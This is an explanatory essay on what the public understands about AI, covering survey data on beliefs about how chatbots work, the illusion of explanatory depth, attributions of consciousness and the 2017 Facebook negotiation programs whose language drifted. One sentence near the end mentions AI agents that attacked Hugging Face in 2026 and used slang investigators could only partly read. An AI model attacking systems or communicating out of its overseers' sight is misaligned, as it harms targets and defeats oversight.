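Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, reports that 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. About half did not use chatbots. Of those who did, roughly 37% were extremely or very confident in using them, and another 45% were somewhat confident.

People easily confuse being able to use a chatbot with knowing its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. She probably wants to know which button to press, and once she knows, she may feel that she understands the speaker.

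A survey of 2,301 American adults in August 2025 tested knowledge of the mechanism more directly. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran it, and Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed the data. While 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, far fewer knew how. Asked what a chatbot does when someone puts a question to it, they answered as follows:

| Answer | Share |
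|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses what words should come next, using patterns it learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Has a human in the background write the answer | 6% |

Random guessing among these four answers would have given each 25%, so the 28% who chose the correct one may include many lucky guesses. The 45% is much harder to explain by chance. (Some chatbots do search the web, but they still compose their answers from what they find.) Regular users did no better, with only 27% choosing correctly. When asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% correctly said that the systems read huge amounts of text, but 33% thought programmers wrote down rules and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions.

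People may be less sure of such beliefs than these figures suggest. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* reports a German survey that tested about 1,000 people on 15 statements. About 12% got none right, and only two people got 14. Someone guessing true or false each time would almost never score zero, so most of that 12% presumably admitted they did not know.

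### How far the public and experts disagree

The best-known comparison of the public with experts concerns hopes and fears, not comprehension. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025). *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. According to eWeek, 51% of the public and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Both groups wanted more personal control over AI and doubted that regulation would be adequate.

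Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021.

People can have this worry without finding AI mysterious. In the February 2026 survey, about seven in ten people expected AI to make their personal information less secure, which someone could fear even from a system they fully understood. Hearing more about AI did not seem to reassure people much. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of those who had heard a lot about AI expected it to harm society, compared with 41% of those who had heard a little. The main difference was that people who had heard a lot were less likely to be unsure (8% compared with 16%) and somewhat more likely to expect a benefit.

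### Machines people think they understand

AI may also look unusually opaque because people compare it with machines they wrongly think they understand. In 2002 Keil and Leonid Rozenblit, another psychologist, named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
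2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the mechanisms. They overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found this illusion of understanding in children and in experts. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that trying to explain one thing can also make people less confident that they understand something unrelated.

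This could distort a comparison. Suppose a woman rates her understanding of a refrigerator at 5 and of a chatbot at 2. If trying to explain them would lower her refrigerator rating to 3 and leave her chatbot rating at 2, most of the original difference came from overrating her understanding of the refrigerator. This is a reason to give less weight to a layperson's feeling that no earlier machine was so mysterious. It doesn't answer Amodei, because he compares what specialists understand, and engineers can explain a refrigerator.

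People can also have the illusion that they understand AI itself, and chatbots may encourage it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people will increasingly think they understand things because they can easily get answers from an outside source. For example, someone who read Claude's schoolbook account of how it added 36 and 59 might wrongly think they understood how it did the sum.

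### Why AI can seem like magic

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in most of its comparisons that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. When the researchers asked 301 people online what they expected, 64% predicted the opposite. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

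In one of seven studies, 1,006 Americans took a 25-question test of AI knowledge, then rated whether they would prefer a person or an AI system to do each of five tasks, such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. Every ten additional correct answers predicted a rating about one point closer to the human end of a seven-point scale. Low scorers were also more likely to agree that AI "seems like wizardry" or would look like a magic show if they could see how it worked. This sense of magic statistically accounted for roughly 10% to 30% of the link between low scores and preferring AI, so most of the link must have other causes.

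In another study, of 1,000 people, low scorers considered AI less capable and feared it more, yet were still slightly more interested in AI products, so a belief that AI is better or safer does not explain their preference. Tully and colleagues think the explanation is awe at a machine doing something that seems to require a human quality. Their last study supports this, because the pattern reversed for tasks that did not seem to require one. Inattentive participants could have produced some of the same results, since they would tend to score badly on the test and give less extreme preferences. The researchers used attention checks, which reduce this problem but may not remove it. The studies also can't show that learning about AI causes the awe to fade, because the researchers did not randomly assign some participants to be taught about it.

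If the magic does fade, it comes from not knowing what experts know. Every question on the test had a known answer. Hinton and Olah would presumably score very well on it, yet they still say nobody fully understands these networks. A student who learns how training works may therefore feel less awe but have better reasons to call the trained network opaque.

The results also give companies a commercial reason to keep AI seeming magical. Tully and colleagues warn that demystifying AI could make it less appealing and suggest that businesses might emphasise its magical side. The American Marketing Association's summary, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), raises the question for marketers of when creating excitement becomes misleading the customer.

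### Whether people think ChatGPT has experiences

A system that writes fluently about its feelings can seem to have a hidden inner life. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) gave 300 Americans a short description of ChatGPT and asked them to rate its capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (clearly some). Two-thirds chose a number above 1, and frequent users gave higher ratings.

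Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* turned this into a much stronger claim than the data support. Someone who answered 2 out of 100 was among the 67%, although she was nearly certain that ChatGPT had no experiences.

About a year later, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 Americans the same question in a follow-up study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025). 57% chose a number above 1, and the median rating was only 6. On average, participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for emotions such as fear and happiness at 12 out of 100, and its capacity for reasoning, planning and similar abilities at 59. They also answered questions about the populations of countries and could change their answers after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. Participants who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent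 took the advice more often, and those who credited it with more emotion took it slightly less often.

Most people seem to regard ChatGPT as fairly clever and probably not conscious. But this impression can depend on how the system words its replies. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review, cites research in which remarks such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone and references to a personal past all made a system seem more conscious. A company can add or remove these features without changing how well anyone understands the network.

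### Facebook's "secret language"

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published a paper about programs that bargained in English. Two programs had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each program had its own point values for the objects and no access to the other's. The researchers first trained the programs to imitate several thousand negotiations between people, then had them practise against each other and rewarded them for the points they won.

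When both programs kept learning, their messages drifted away from English. One program wrote "balls have zero" and then repeated "to me" over and over. The reward depended on points and not on grammar. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared the drift to someone saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an object. The team wanted programs that could bargain with people, so it let only one program learn and kept the other fixed as an imitation of a human negotiator. The paper mentioned the problem and this remedy in passing.

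A few weeks later, news outlets ran headlines saying Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented a secret language. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down AI. The researchers themselves do not seem to have worked out what every repetition meant. Unlike readers of the headlines, though, they knew why the drift had happened and how to prevent it.

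The 2017 story exaggerated something real. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 developed slang that investigators could only partly interpret. But the drift in language in 2017 was an ordinary result of what the researchers had rewarded.

### Where the public and insiders part

Insiders and the public can agree that AI is poorly understood but need different remedies. A good lesson would remove much of the public's ignorance. Olah already knows enough to teach that lesson, so he needs new research instead.

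Headlines exaggerate the mystery of AI more than the public does in surveys. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 29% of people named chatbots as the first technology that AI brought to mind, and only 8% named robots or science fiction. The strangest claims spread mostly through reporting, as with the secret language, the program that supposedly taught itself Bengali and the joke about a 250,000-page proof. In each case, someone who knew the details could have given an ordinary explanation to anyone who asked.

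Many people also picture chatbots as much less opaque than they are. In the 2025 survey, 72% of respondents chose an explanation in which a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, follows a script or passes questions to a human. If a chatbot worked in any of these ways, someone could say exactly where each answer came from.

The belief that a language model looks up its answers in a database could affect what people ask of AI companies. Someone who believes this will expect a company to correct a false statement by finding and editing an entry. She may also suspect that a company which cannot explain a harmful answer is hiding the explanation, and companies do sometimes hide things. But a language model has no such entries to edit. Its developers can change its instructions or train it further, and then they have to test whether the false statement has gone and whether anything else has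 changed.
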